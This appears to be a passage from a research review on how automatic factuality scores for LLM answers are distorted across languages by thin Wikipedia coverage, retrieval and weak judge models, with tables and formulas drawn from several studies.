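Smaller judge models appear to have more trouble reading the evidence. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 190 claims per language from published fact-checks. Each claim came with the fact-checkers' own article as evidence, from which GPT-4o-mini had deleted the sentences that gave away the verdict. Because the evidence was supplied, coverage and retrieval should have had little effect on the results.

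| Language of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they use translations of the same Greek and Romanian claims, while the four languages have different sets of claims that may differ in difficulty. Llama's accuracy on the Greek and Romanian claims more than doubled when they were translated.

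However, the figures cannot give a value for $j$, the chance that a judge accepts a true claim on good evidence, because the test contained no claims labelled "supported". Fact-checkers had refuted 622 of the 760 claims, and the rest had insufficient or conflicting evidence. Shah counted an answer as correct only if the judge returned "refuted". A judge that replied "not enough evidence" to a false claim got no credit, although in a two-label factuality score that reply would correctly produce "unsupported". The counting method is also unclear. Llama's German accuracy corresponds to 134 of 190 claims, but only 109 German claims were refuted, so the figure must include some verdicts of "refuted" on claims that fact-checkers had not refuted.

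Azime and colleagues included roughly equal numbers of true claims, refuted claims, and claims that the document does not settle. In the African languages, most of the open models they tried as judges were right about a third of the time, even with the document in the prompt, which is no better than guessing among the three labels. Gemma 3 27B came close to 60%. Marking the relevant sentences did not consistently help, which the researchers take as a sign that models were relying on memory.

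Some of this failure has little to do with language. AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted to African languages, also scored 33% on the health claims in English. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy in African languages from 34% to 77%, so it could evidently read the documents well enough but needed examples to interpret the task correctly. Testing a judge without examples may therefore make its reading ability look worse than it is.

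*BabelJudge* (2026) reports a different kind of unreliability. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose the better of two responses in Swahili, it kept the same choice only 48% of the time after the responses swapped places. This task differs from checking a claim against a passage, but a judge that depends so much on the order of its input is hard to trust with either.

### Detectors that need no reference

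An automatic checker's accuracy need not fall as much as that of the model it checks. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) studied programs that predict, without looking anything up, whether a model's answer is wrong in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*. One kind uses a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Two others give the model the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers vary. These detectors have no reference corpus, so gaps in Wikipedia can't hurt them when they run.

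The researchers asked four models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 70B, short factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy averaged 64% lower in Bengali and 66% lower in Urdu than in English. The researchers measured detectors by AUROC, the chance (here out of 100) that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The activation-based detector averaged 79 in English and scored only 6% lower in Bengali and 11% lower in Urdu.

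This comparison makes the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 50. The Urdu detector lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing, which is still much less than the models lost. The difference disappears on multiple-choice humanities questions. Bengali accuracy was 36% lower than English accuracy and AUROC was 22% lower, but after subtracting the scores expected from guessing (25% accuracy with four options, and an AUROC of 50), both were around 60% lower.

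The detectors in these results were trained and tested in the same language. Datta and colleagues also trained a version on English alone, using the models' attention patterns. Its average AUROC on the capitals questions was 80 in English but about 56 in Bengali and 52 in Urdu, hardly better than guessing. Training on all five languages together recovered most of the loss.

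## How large the error is, by language and by subject

Researchers can measure how much of a low score comes from missing evidence by checking the same answer against different references. Suppose annotators confirm 60% of its claims using one Wikipedia article and 95% using the whole web. The difference must come from the reference. Vu and colleagues made this comparison for model-written biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. Their experiments, from the first half of 2024, still seem to be the most direct measurement of the error outside English.

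### The same biographies checked three ways

GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) and Gemini Pro 1.0 were each given 100 names per language and asked to write biographies in that language. The names covered several world regions and five levels of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The scores exclude unusable replies, such as GPT-4's 27 refusals in Spanish and Gemini's 40 irrelevant replies in Bengali.

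The main comparison covered 32 biographies per language. Native speakers checked the claims against Wikipedia and then against the whole internet, and the researchers treated the internet labels as correct. The researchers also ran the automatic pipeline, in which a retriever picked eight passages from the subject's native article and Gemini Pro judged each claim. The table gives the percentage of claims supported under each method and the two losses in percentage points.

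| Biographies | Annotators, whole internet | Annotators, one native article | Automatic pipeline | Lost to coverage | Lost to retrieval and judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 97.3 | 88.4 | 72.8 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 90.5 | 81.9 | 73.7 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 97.5 | 61.2 | 53.0 | 36.3 | 8.2 |
| Gemini, Spanish | 82.9 | 75.3 | 63.3 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Gemini, Arabic | 69.2 | 60.9 | 56.4 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
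| Gemini, Bengali | 82.0 | 57.8 | 43.8 | 24.2 | 14.0 |

Annotators with internet access confirmed 97.5% of the claims in GPT-4's Bengali biographies, but 61.2% when they had only the subject's Bengali article. They read the article in full, so most of the 36-point drop must come from information missing from it, not from weak retrieval or judging. The pipeline used the same article and gave 53.0%, so retrieval and judging lowered the score by another 8 points.

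In Spanish and Arabic, gaps in Wikipedia's coverage lowered factuality scores by only about 9 points for GPT-4 and 8 for Gemini. In Spanish, the retriever and the judge distorted the scores more than the gaps did.

According to the internet labels, GPT-4 was equally accurate in Spanish and Bengali, and Gemini was nearly so. But the pipeline scored both models about 20 points lower in Bengali than in Spanish. Someone who saw only the automatic scores would conclude that both models make up far more in Bengali than in Spanish.

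### Coverage and sensitivity in the three languages

The drop in the score slightly understates how many true claims the pipeline rejects, because it also accepts some false ones, and those push the score back up. Vu and colleagues publish enough detail to separate the two. Let $T$ be the share of claims that are true by the internet labels, $W$ the share that the native article supports, and $A$ the share on which the two sets of human labels agree. Coverage, the share of true claims that the article supports, is then

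$$c=\frac{W+T+A-1}{2T}$$

For GPT-4's Bengali biographies, $W$ is 0.612, $T$ is 0.975 and $A$ is 0.627, so coverage is 0.62. The next table gives this estimate for all six sets of biographies, along with the pipeline's sensitivity (the share of true claims it labels supported) and the share of its "unsupported" labels that were given to true claims. The last two figures are calculated from the published error rates.

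| Biographies | Coverage | Sensitivity | "Unsupported" labels that fell on true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 90% | 74% | 93% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 90% | 78% | 76% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 62% | 54% | 95% |
| Gemini, Spanish | 91% | 73% | 62% |
| Gemini, Arabic | 87% | 75% | 41% |
| Gemini, Bengali | 69% | 53% | 69% |

In Bengali, the pipeline rejected nearly half of all true claims, whichever model wrote them. Of the GPT-4 claims it marked unsupported in Bengali, 95% were true, partly because GPT-4's Bengali biographies contained few false claims. Gemini's Arabic biographies contained many more, and most of the claims the pipeline marked unsupported there were false.

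If the judge accepted almost nothing without evidence, dividing sensitivity by coverage gives roughly the share of covered claims that were still accepted after retrieval and judging. For GPT-4's biographies, this is 82% in Spanish and 87% in both Arabic and Bengali. For Gemini's, it is 80% in Spanish, 85% in Arabic and 76% in Bengali. Retrieval and judging therefore seem to work better in Bengali than in Spanish for GPT-4's biographies, but worse for Gemini's. Coverage is much lower in Bengali than in Spanish for both models.

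Most of the facts missing from the Bengali articles were apparently missing from the rest of Bengali Wikipedia too. When annotators could use the whole Wikipedia edition in the biography's language instead of one article, the scores of GPT-4's biographies rose by about 3 points in Spanish and 5 in Arabic, but by less than half a point in Bengali. The scores of Gemini's biographies rose by just under 3 points in each language.

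### Sample size and the internet as a standard

Thirty-two biographies are a small sample, even though they contain many claims, because claims about one person depend on the same article and so succeed or fail together. Suppose the coverage loss varied between people with a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumed figure, as the paper does not report the spread). The average over 32 people would then have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. Bengali's loss of 36 points would still clearly exceed Spanish's 9, but chance could explain why Spanish loses 16 points to retrieval and judging while Arabic loses 8.

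For each model and language, annotators also checked every usable reply out of 100 against one native-language article. This larger set of biographies suggests that the small set exaggerates the contrast.

| Biographies | Supported by one native article, 32-biography set | Supported by one native article, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 61.2% | 72.0% |
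| Gemini, Spanish | 75.3% | 67.2% |
| Gemini, Bengali | 57.8% | 58.8% |

For GPT-4, the gap between Spanish and Bengali shrinks from 27 points to 11. Nobody checked the larger set against the internet, so its true accuracy is unknown. If it were as accurate as the smaller set, GPT-4's coverage loss would be about 14 points in Spanish and 26 in Bengali, so a loss of 36 points in Bengali looks like the upper end of a plausible range.

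The internet labels can also be wrong, because a web search can lead to pages that copy Wikipedia's mistakes or that a chatbot wrote. Some claims are so vague or trivial that almost any search would confirm them. One of GPT-4's claims was that the footballer Sarr "is skilful", and one in the researchers' test of claim extraction was that Olympique Alès "is a team". A score of 97.5% for a 2024 model writing in Bengali may therefore be somewhat too high. But true facts that are not on the web still count as unsupported, which makes the labels too strict for some local subjects.

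Generous labelling could explain the Bengali result only if it were very common. If one in ten of the Bengali claims that annotators accepted using internet sources were false, GPT-4's accuracy would be about 88%. Even if the Bengali articles supported none of those false claims, thin coverage would still lower the score by about 27 points.

Annotators also disagree. In the Wikipedia-based labelling, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 100 is perfect) was 79.8 in Spanish, 73.1 in Arabic and 80.2 in Bengali. If about 70% of the claims are supported, two annotators would label roughly one claim in ten differently at these values. Differences of two or three points between conditions are therefore too small to interpret.

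The paper's own tables differ by about that much. An appendix gives GPT-4's Arabic biographies an internet score of 92.2%, while the main text gives 90.5%. The appendix also puts the accuracy of the one-article labels in Bengali at around 90%. That can't be right, because if 97.5% of the claims are true and the article supports about 60%, at least 37% of the labels must be wrong. The main text's figure of 62.7% is consistent with the other figures.

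The loss to retrieval and judging also depends heavily on the judge. When GPT-4 replaced Gemini Pro as the judge, using the same Bengali articles, biographies written by GPT-4 scored 91.7%, about 30 points above the share of claims that human readers found in those articles. As the judge, GPT-4 often accepted claims from memory. A newer judge could likewise change this second loss a great deal, but not the first, because the annotators' score depends only on the claims and the article.

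The models' age affects coverage slightly, but less than it affects the rest of the pipeline. A newer response model may include more obscure facts, which a short article is less likely to contain. Wikipedia articles have also grown since 2024.

### Local and international people

Vu and colleagues chose the 32 biographies from four groups, by whether the person was local or international and popular or unpopular. "Local" meant a native speaker of the language or a resident of a region where most people speak it. The local region was Spain and South America for Spanish, the Arab world for Arabic, and the whole "Indic region" for Bengali. The researchers then compared labels from the native article and the English article with the internet labels, to see which Wikipedia was right more often.

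The Spanish edition did better than the English edition for popular local people but worse for less popular international people. The Arabic edition also did better than the English for popular local people, but the English did better for international people, both popular and less popular. The English edition did better than the Bengali in all four groups, with the largest lead for international people.

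These results fit volunteers' tendency to write about subjects close to home. The Bengali edition seems too thin for its editors' local interest to compensate. Using the English edition did not fully solve the problem for Bengali, because grading against it was less accurate for local people than for international ones. A grader that always uses English will therefore still make more mistakes about the people Bengali readers are most likely to ask about.

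The definition of "local" may have put the Bengali edition at a disadvantage. A Tamil film star from Chennai would count as local for Bengali, although Bengali editors have no special reason to write about her. A test limited to people from Bangladesh and West Bengal might have favoured the Bengali edition more. The popularity groups are also loosely defined, because people of medium popularity could go into either. If the 32 biographies were split evenly, each group had eight, so one unusually good article could decide which edition won.

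*Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties* (2026) provides further evidence that small Wikipedia editions can contain facts that larger ones lack. Its dataset consists of handmade questions on Cantonese and Bavarian subjects, with answers that appear on a page of the local Wikipedia but not on its counterpart in Mandarin or German. Such facts were chosen deliberately, so the dataset can't show how common they are. But it shows that a grader can lose evidence by moving to a bigger edition, even one in a closely related language.

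### Replacing the English article with a translated one

Vu and colleagues measured the loss with human readers, and Shafayat and colleagues, also in 2024, measured it in the automatic score. Shafayat's team took 157 people from the original FActScore study, whose biographies already had human labels, and replaced each person's English Wikipedia article with one from another language edition, translated into English by GPT-3.5. The biographies stayed the same, and the checking was all done in English.

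The error is the human score minus the automatic one. It was close to zero with the English article, larger but still fairly small with French, Spanish and German articles, and larger again with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic articles. Most of the exact values appear only in graphs, but the text reports an error of 0.2 when the pipeline used articles from several Asian languages together. Using only one of them was worse, so a single Asian-language edition put the score off by more than 20 points out of 100.

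The error fell roughly linearly as the translated articles got longer. To see if this also held for long articles, the researchers used the 100 people per language with the longest native articles, whom they had also used to compare article lengths. They had a model write a new English biography of each person, then scored it against both the English article and the translated native one. Again, the two scores were closer when the native article was longer.

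Length is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 may also have translated Bengali articles less faithfully than French ones, though a separate test suggests that translation did only limited harm. The researchers had GPT-4 translate the human-labelled biographies into eight languages, then ran them through their pipeline, which uses GPT-3.5 to translate them back. Average errors stayed between −1.5 and +4 points, far below 20. But the biographies were short, and encyclopedia articles may be harder to translate.

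The experiment's design also favours English. The human labels came from English Wikipedia, so an article matched them best if it contained the same facts as the English one. Confirming a true claim from a Korean article would count as an error if the English article left that claim out. The method therefore can't show whether the Korean article would have been the better reference for the Korean subjects whom English Wikipedia covers badly.

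It also leaves out the worst cases, the people who had no article in a given language's edition and so could not be tested. This is why the number of people varied from language to language. A grader for that language would still have to score answers about them, and with a single-article reference it would find nothing.

The two studies use different standards, one based on the internet and the other on English Wikipedia, but in both a Bengali article loses much more than a Spanish one. Neither can give a fixed correction for a language, because the loss depends on which people are chosen and how long their articles are.

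### Rivers, disasters and cars

Biographies are a special case, because encyclopedias cover people extensively. In 2026, *The Chronicles of RiDiC* extended the method to 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. It divided each kind of subject into three tiers by 2024 page views on English Wikipedia. Each tier accounts for a third of all views, so the top tier contains very few subjects. The 81 most viewed rivers, including the Yangtze and the Jordan, drew as many views as thousands of obscure ones.

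GPT-5, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote about these subjects in English, and in Chinese where the subject had a Chinese page. A modified FActScore pipeline scored each answer against different sets of evidence. The basic score uses only the subject's own Wikipedia page in the language of the answer. "+search" adds the top ten pages that Wikipedia's search function returns for the subject's name. "+linked pages" instead adds every page that links to the subject, and is available only for the least viewed tier. Every score uses the same answers, and the judge always receives the five highest-ranked paragraphs, however many pages the retriever can choose from.

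Extra pages can confirm claims that a subject's own page doesn't support. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought localised flooding and never reached hurricane strength. The storm's own page supported neither claim. Adding search results confirmed the flooding, and adding linked pages confirmed both claims.

This table gives GPT-5's scores, as percentages, for the most and least viewed subjects.

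| Subjects | English, own page | English, +search | Chinese, own page | Chinese, +search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, most viewed | 74 | 66 | 50 | 37 |
| Rivers, least viewed | 50 | 53 | 35 | 15 |
| Disasters, most viewed | 88 | 76 | 45 | 46 |
| Disasters, least viewed | 63 | 62 | 39 | 15 |
| Cars, most viewed | 77 | 67 | 45 | 38 |
| Cars, least viewed | 63 | 59 | 40 | 27 |

Adding pages can't remove evidence from the reference corpus, since the subject's own page stays in it. If a score falls, the new pages may have pushed useful paragraphs out of the top five or led the judge to wrong verdicts, or the judge may have wrongly accepted some claims before. GPT-5's Chinese score for little-known disasters fell from 39% to 15%, so at least 24 points depended on which five paragraphs the judge read. Linked pages also gave 15%. These rows are therefore weak evidence about coverage in Chinese,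 because the ranking problem hides any gain.

The smaller models' English results give a better view of coverage. For the least viewed disasters, search results raised Llama's score from 43% to 48% and Qwen's from 42% to 46%. Both models also gained 4 points on the least viewed rivers. These gains suggest that the subject's own page left out facts that were elsewhere on Wikipedia. Some of the gain could be spurious, because search results may include pages about a different subject with the same name (English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers). Linked pages avoid that confusion, and they raised the same two models' scores on rivers and disasters by 2 to 6 points.

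A low score for an obscure river can also reflect real errors in the model's answer. To check this, the researchers compared the river lengths in the English answers with those in Wikidata, which lists length as a number, so no retriever had to find a supporting passage. For the most viewed rivers, Llama's figures were off by 7% on average and Qwen's by 3%. For the least viewed, Llama's were off by 63% and Qwen's by 80%. The small models make up facts about obscure rivers, so much of the drop in their scores reflects real errors.

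GPT-5's score for rivers fell from 74% to 50%, but its average error rose only from 10% to 17%, so missing evidence may account for more of its drop than of the small models'. The comparison is inconclusive because length is one of the easier facts to know and Wikidata contains errors. In September 2025, for example, Wikidata listed the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia listed it as 156.

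The gap between English and Chinese is harder to break down by cause. Across all tiers, GPT-5 scored 55% in English and 38% in Chinese for rivers, 66% and 40% for disasters, and 67% and 42% for cars. But it wrote separate answers in each language, and the Chinese figures cover only subjects with a Chinese page, so both the text and the list of subjects differ. The judges also differed, with Llama 3.1 8B checking the English answers and Qwen 2.5 7B the Chinese ones.

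Part of the gap can be estimated. The researchers translated the claims and Wikipedia pages of the original FActScore data into Chinese, so that both languages had the same facts available. The pipeline then gave an average score of 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from human annotators. This loss of about 8 points came from translation, retrieval or judging, not from gaps in Chinese Wikipedia. If the new answers lose a similar amount, some mixture of weaker answers and thinner Chinese pages must explain the remaining 9 to 18 points.

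Those Chinese pages are often very thin. In the dataset's source data, 11,204 rivers had a Chinese page, but only 2,984 remained after removing stubs, which are pages that editors mark as too short. The dataset excludes stubs and pages under 200 characters because they offer nothing to check the answers against. Its scores therefore probably understate the problem for rivers in general.

The results by region show no consistent pattern. In English, GPT-5 scored higher on rivers in the Americas (62%) than on rivers in Europe (45%), but lower on disasters in the Americas (66%) than on disasters in Europe (74%). Its score on disasters in Africa was high, at 78%, but is based on only 18 events. The regions are also too broad to identify local subjects. The dataset groups Asia with Australia and Oceania, so rivers in Sichuan and Queensland fall in the same region, and the figures can't be used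 to test whether Chinese Wikipedia is a better reference for China.

### Newer evidence from English

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Vu and colleagues' experiment with newer models and human labels based on the whole internet. The closest recent work is in English, where coverage should be best.

For *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. It started with the engineer Vannevar Bush and then covered the subjects its own articles linked to, so the model chose what to cover. For a sample of subjects that Wikipedia covers, another model extracted up to ten claims from each article, compared them with the Wikipedia page, and gave each claim one of three labels.

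Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and had insufficient evidence for 30.5%. Any number of the undecided claims may be true, so the accuracy of these articles could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The automatic labels are also imperfect. In a balanced sample of 99 claims, the judge marked 33 as refuted and a human annotator marked 24.

Those percentages cover only subjects with a Wikipedia page. Wikipedia had no page for about 43% of the subjects that GPT-5-mini brought up, so a grader limited to English Wikipedia would have found no article on them. For these subjects, Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. Where they found usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims. This lower figure could reflect the model's weaker knowledge of obscure subjects, thinner sources, or both.

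The choice of reference can also shift scores by more than the differences a benchmark is meant to detect. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for reducing factual errors and tested the results on 495 biography prompts and three other question sets. They checked the biographies with VeriScore, which uses web search. Changing the source of evidence moved the scores more than any of the five training methods.

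## How uneven coverage biases comparisons between languages

Researchers mostly use factuality scores to compare languages or models. Because coverage varies between languages, the share of true claims that a pipeline rejects varies too, and this can put the scores in the wrong order. If the pipeline rejected the same share in every language, all the scores would be too low but their order would still be right.

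### What a score gap contains

The expected score is $S=\pi\cdot se+(1-\pi)(1-sp)$, where $\pi$ is the share of claims that are true, $se$ the pipeline's sensitivity and $sp$ its specificity. Suppose a pipeline scores answers in languages A and B and has the same specificity in both. Subtracting the two scores gives

$$S_A-S_B=\pi_A\,se_A-\pi_B\,se_B-(\pi_A-\pi_B)(1-sp)$$

Adding and subtracting $\pi_B\,se_A$ and regrouping turns this into

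$$S_A-S_B=(\pi_A-\pi_B)(se_A+sp-1)+\pi_B(se_A-se_B)$$

The term containing $\pi_A-\pi_B$ is the real difference in accuracy, shrunk by a factor below 1 for any imperfect pipeline. The other term, $\pi_B(se_A-se_B)$, comes from the pipeline alone, so it remains even when the answers in both languages are equally accurate.

Differences in the pipeline's sensitivity between languages can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose 80% of the claims are true in language A and 90% in language B, specificity is 0.95 in both, and sensitivity is 0.80 in A but 0.55 in B. A then scores 65% and B scores 50%, although B is 10 points more accurate. B's higher accuracy moves the gap by 7.5 points in its favour, but its lower sensitivity moves the gap by 22.5 points in favour of A. With these accuracies, the ranking is reversed whenever sensitivity is more than about 8 points lower in B than in A. In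 Vu and colleagues' data, the sensitivity gap between Spanish and Bengali was about 20 points.

The part of the gap that comes from the pipeline is proportional to $\pi_B$, so it grows as models improve. With the same two sensitivities, the measured gap is 15 points for a model that is right 60% of the time in both languages and 24.5 points for one that is right 98% of the time. A newer model can appear less consistent across languages than an older one just because it makes fewer mistakes.

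Collecting more answers doesn't correct this bias. With 100 independent claims per language, the 15-point gap in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 13.5 points. With 10,000 claims the margin shrinks to 1.4 points, which makes the estimate look more certain, but the estimate is still 15 when the true difference is −10.

Comparing models within one language is safer than comparing them across languages. If the pipeline is equally sensitive to all the models, and $se+sp$ is above 1, their ranking stays the same and only the differences shrink. But sensitivity also depends on which facts a model includes. Suppose one model answering in Swahili is 95% accurate and includes local details, such as where a novelist taught, so the pipeline confirms just 60% of its true claims. Another is 85% accurate but keeps to well-known facts, and the pipeline confirms 70% of its true claims. With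 a specificity of 0.95, the more accurate model scores 57% and the other scores 60%.

### Six models in 19 languages

In 2024, Chataigner and colleagues tested the effect of changing the reference while keeping the answers fixed. They used six open models, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen2 and Aya 23 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. The prompt had three wordings, each given both in the target language and in English, with the English version naming the target language. This produced about 330,000 replies, and the researchers dropped those that were in the wrong language or had too few distinct words.

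They scored the rest in three ways. First, they used GPT-4 to translate the replies to English prompts into English, then compared them with English Wikipedia. Second, they did the same with the replies to native-language prompts. Third, they compared the untranslated replies to native-language prompts with the Wikipedia edition in that language. Mistral 7B extracted and judged the claims in all three. The table gives average scores in percent, with languages grouped by their share of Common Crawl.

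| Languages | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Native prompt, English Wikipedia | Native prompt, native Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High-resource: Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Polish | 70.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium-resource: Vietnamese, Turkish, Persian, Korean, Arabic, Hungarian, Thai, Hindi | 64.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| Low-resource: Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili, Javanese | 56.9 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

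The last two columns show scores for the same replies. Switching from English to native Wikipedia lowered the average by 10.8 points in the high-resource languages, 13.5 in the medium-resource ones and 3.2 in the low-resource ones. It also more than doubled the gap between English and the medium-resource languages, from 10.5 points to 22.5.

Whether Llama 3 70B shows a gap between languages depends on the reference. It scored between 66.7% and 68.6% in all four language groups against English Wikipedia, but its score fell steadily from 67.1% in English to 49.8% in the low-resource languages when the reference was each language's own edition.

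Some model rankings also changed. In the high-resource languages, Qwen2 72B was narrowly first when scored against English Wikipedia but third when scored against the native editions, behind both Aya models. Llama 3 70B was 4.9 points ahead of the 8B version with the English reference but 0.7 points behind it with the native ones.

These drops could come from Mistral having to work in the native language as well as from missing facts. Chataigner and colleagues noticed that it often translated claims into English while extracting them, without being asked to. The retriever then had to match English claims with passages in, say, Korean. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of coverage, retrieval and judging.

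The English row shows how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to coverage. English answers are checked against English Wikipedia in both columns, so the score shouldn't change, yet it fell by 1.5 points. The average number of claims per answer rose from 82 to 103, which suggests that the translation step had shortened or reworded even the English text. For Qwen2 72B, the English score fell by 3.3 points. The 3.2-point drop in the low-resource average is therefore hard to tell apart from a processing effect.

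### Why the low-resource average hardly moved

The average score for the low-resource languages hardly changed, because three models' scores rose and three fell. These languages should have had the largest drop, since their Wikipedia editions are the thinnest.

| Model, low-resource languages | English Wikipedia | Native Wikipedia | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 35B | 28.3 | 38.0 | +9.7 |
| Aya 23 8B | 28.4 | 41.7 | +13.3 |
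| Qwen2 7B | 37.8 | 42.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3 | 46.0 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.4 | 48.7 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.4 | 49.8 | −17.6 |

A thinner reference can't by itself raise a score. The most likely explanation is that Mistral accepted many claims it should have rejected because it knows these languages badly. The six models' scores spanned 39 points against English Wikipedia but only 12 against the native editions. If the judge's sensitivity ($se$) and specificity ($sp$) were the same for all six models within each pipeline, the factor $se+sp-1$ would be about 70% smaller in the native pipeline. The factor is zero for a judge that guesses, and every model then gets the same score.

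The gap formula assumed equal specificity, which probably fails here. When specificity differs, the shrinking factor uses $sp_A$, and the gap gains another term:

$$(1-\pi_B)(sp_B-sp_A)$$

If the judge is more lenient in language B, this term is negative and raises B's score relative to A's. The effect is largest for answers with many false claims, which fits the large gains for Aya. In the low-resource languages, missing evidence therefore probably lowered the scores of good answers while a lenient judge raised those of bad answers, so the average of the two looks stable.

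A smaller $\pi$, the share of claims that are true, also limits how far a loss of sensitivity can lower a score. A 30-point loss of sensitivity lowers the score by 27 points when 90% of the claims are true, but by 12 points when 40% are.

The penalty for short answers may also have contributed. In the low-resource languages, Aya 23 8B's answers contained an average of 36 claims in the original language but only 19 after translation. Chataigner and colleagues describe the penalty as optional, but if they applied it, it would have lowered the scores of some translated answers without affecting the same answers in the original language.

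The group average is even less certain because the models rarely wrote in Malay or Javanese when asked to, which left few replies in those languages to score. Scores in low-resource languages also varied more with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of about 9 or 10 points across the three wordings, compared with about 5 in English.

For all of these scores, Chataigner and colleagues used only the summary of each Wikipedia article as the reference. A summary omits most of what the article says about a person's schooling, family and minor works. This lowers coverage in English too, so the English score of about 72% probably understates how accurate the answers were.

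The effect of using summaries on the gaps between languages is less clear. Summaries remove much of the advantage English gets from its long articles, which would make the gaps smaller, but an opening passage in Swahili may be just a sentence or two. The drops in the table therefore can't be used to estimate the drops for a grader that reads whole articles.

### Which people get into the sample

All 485 people in that sample have a page in each of the 19 languages, including Swahili and Javanese, whose editions had about 80,000 and 73,000 pages. Few people outside international politics, sport and entertainment have pages in all 19. Americans are by far the largest group in the sample, and English is the most common language.

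Requiring every subject to have an article in all the languages compared prevents answers from unfairly losing all their points because an article is missing. It also removes the subjects on which language editions differ most. The rule excludes a Tanzanian novelist with a Swahili page but no Polish one, as well as a Polish mayor with no Swahili page. The remaining people are those whom English Wikipedia covers best, so it looks like a better reference than it would for a more typical set of questions. Adding a twentieth language would shrink the list again and tilt it further toward internationally known people.

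Choosing people separately for each language brings local subjects back, but it makes scores harder to compare between languages. If the Korean questions are about Korean governors and the French ones about French painters, a gap between the scores may arise only because governors are harder to write about.

Other kinds of benchmarks have the same problem. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), the datasets that cover the most languages contain the most translated material and the least from local culture.

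### National leaders and a shared English reference

Using the same reference for every language at least avoids checking English answers against a long article and Korean answers against a short one. Shafayat and colleagues did this when they compared nine languages in early 2024. They asked models to write biographies of the people who led various countries in 2015, had GPT-3.5 translate the answers into English, and checked them all against English Wikipedia. They argued that scores would be hard to compare if each language had its own knowledge base, and that the components of the scoring software worked best in English.

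Their main results are for GPT-4 (the November 2023 preview). The table adds three of the other models they tested, using the same leaders and reference.

| Language of the answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.57 | 0.633 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| German | 0.57 | 0.627 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Swahili | 0.59 | 0.619 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.615 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
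| French | 0.59 | 0.613 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.582 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Arabic | 0.24 | 0.515 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Korean | 0.18 | 0.487 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Chinese | 0.40 | 0.487 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The ranking of languages by score doesn't follow the amount of text available in each. GPT-4 scored slightly higher in Swahili than in English, and Chinese tied for last. This may be partly because the score doesn't measure how many facts an answer contains. GPT-4's English biographies were much longer than its Bengali ones and had many more correct facts, but the two got similar scores.

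English Wikipedia is a neutral reference only if it is as likely to contain a true claim from a Korean answer as one from an English answer. Chataigner and colleagues tested something close to this. They translated the Wikipedia summaries of their 485 people from the other 18 languages into English and scored them against the English summaries as if a model had written them. The English summaries, compared with themselves, mostly scored between 90% and 100%. The translated summaries scored much lower, although volunteers had presumably written most of them from real sources. Contradictions or bad translations may explain some of the gap, and full English articles would have confirmed more of the claims. But accurate text written for Korean or Hindi readers can evidently look unreliable when it is checked against an English summary.

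For national leaders, this bias seems fairly small. GPT-4's Korean biographies scored 0.490 for Asian leaders and 0.481 for African ones, and its Chinese biographies scored 0.479 and 0.453. If Korean answers had lost points for including facts known mainly in Korea, they should have scored lowest on leaders from nearby countries.

Translation explains a little more of the gap. In Shafayat and colleagues' translation test, the pipeline underrated the Chinese versions by about 5 points relative to English and the Korean versions by about 2. The full gap is 13 points for both languages, so most of it may be a real difference in GPT-4's accuracy. Scores also varied far more from leader to leader in Chinese and Korean, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.21, against 0.09 in English. Perhaps GPT-4 wrote adequately about most leaders but failed badly on some, for example because it did not recognise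 a transliterated name.

English Wikipedia has detailed articles on nearly all heads of government, which makes them an easy case. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia has a Western bias. With a shared English reference, local politicians who have no English article would score badly whichever language the model used, so the languages would still get similar scores.

### Questions built from a known article

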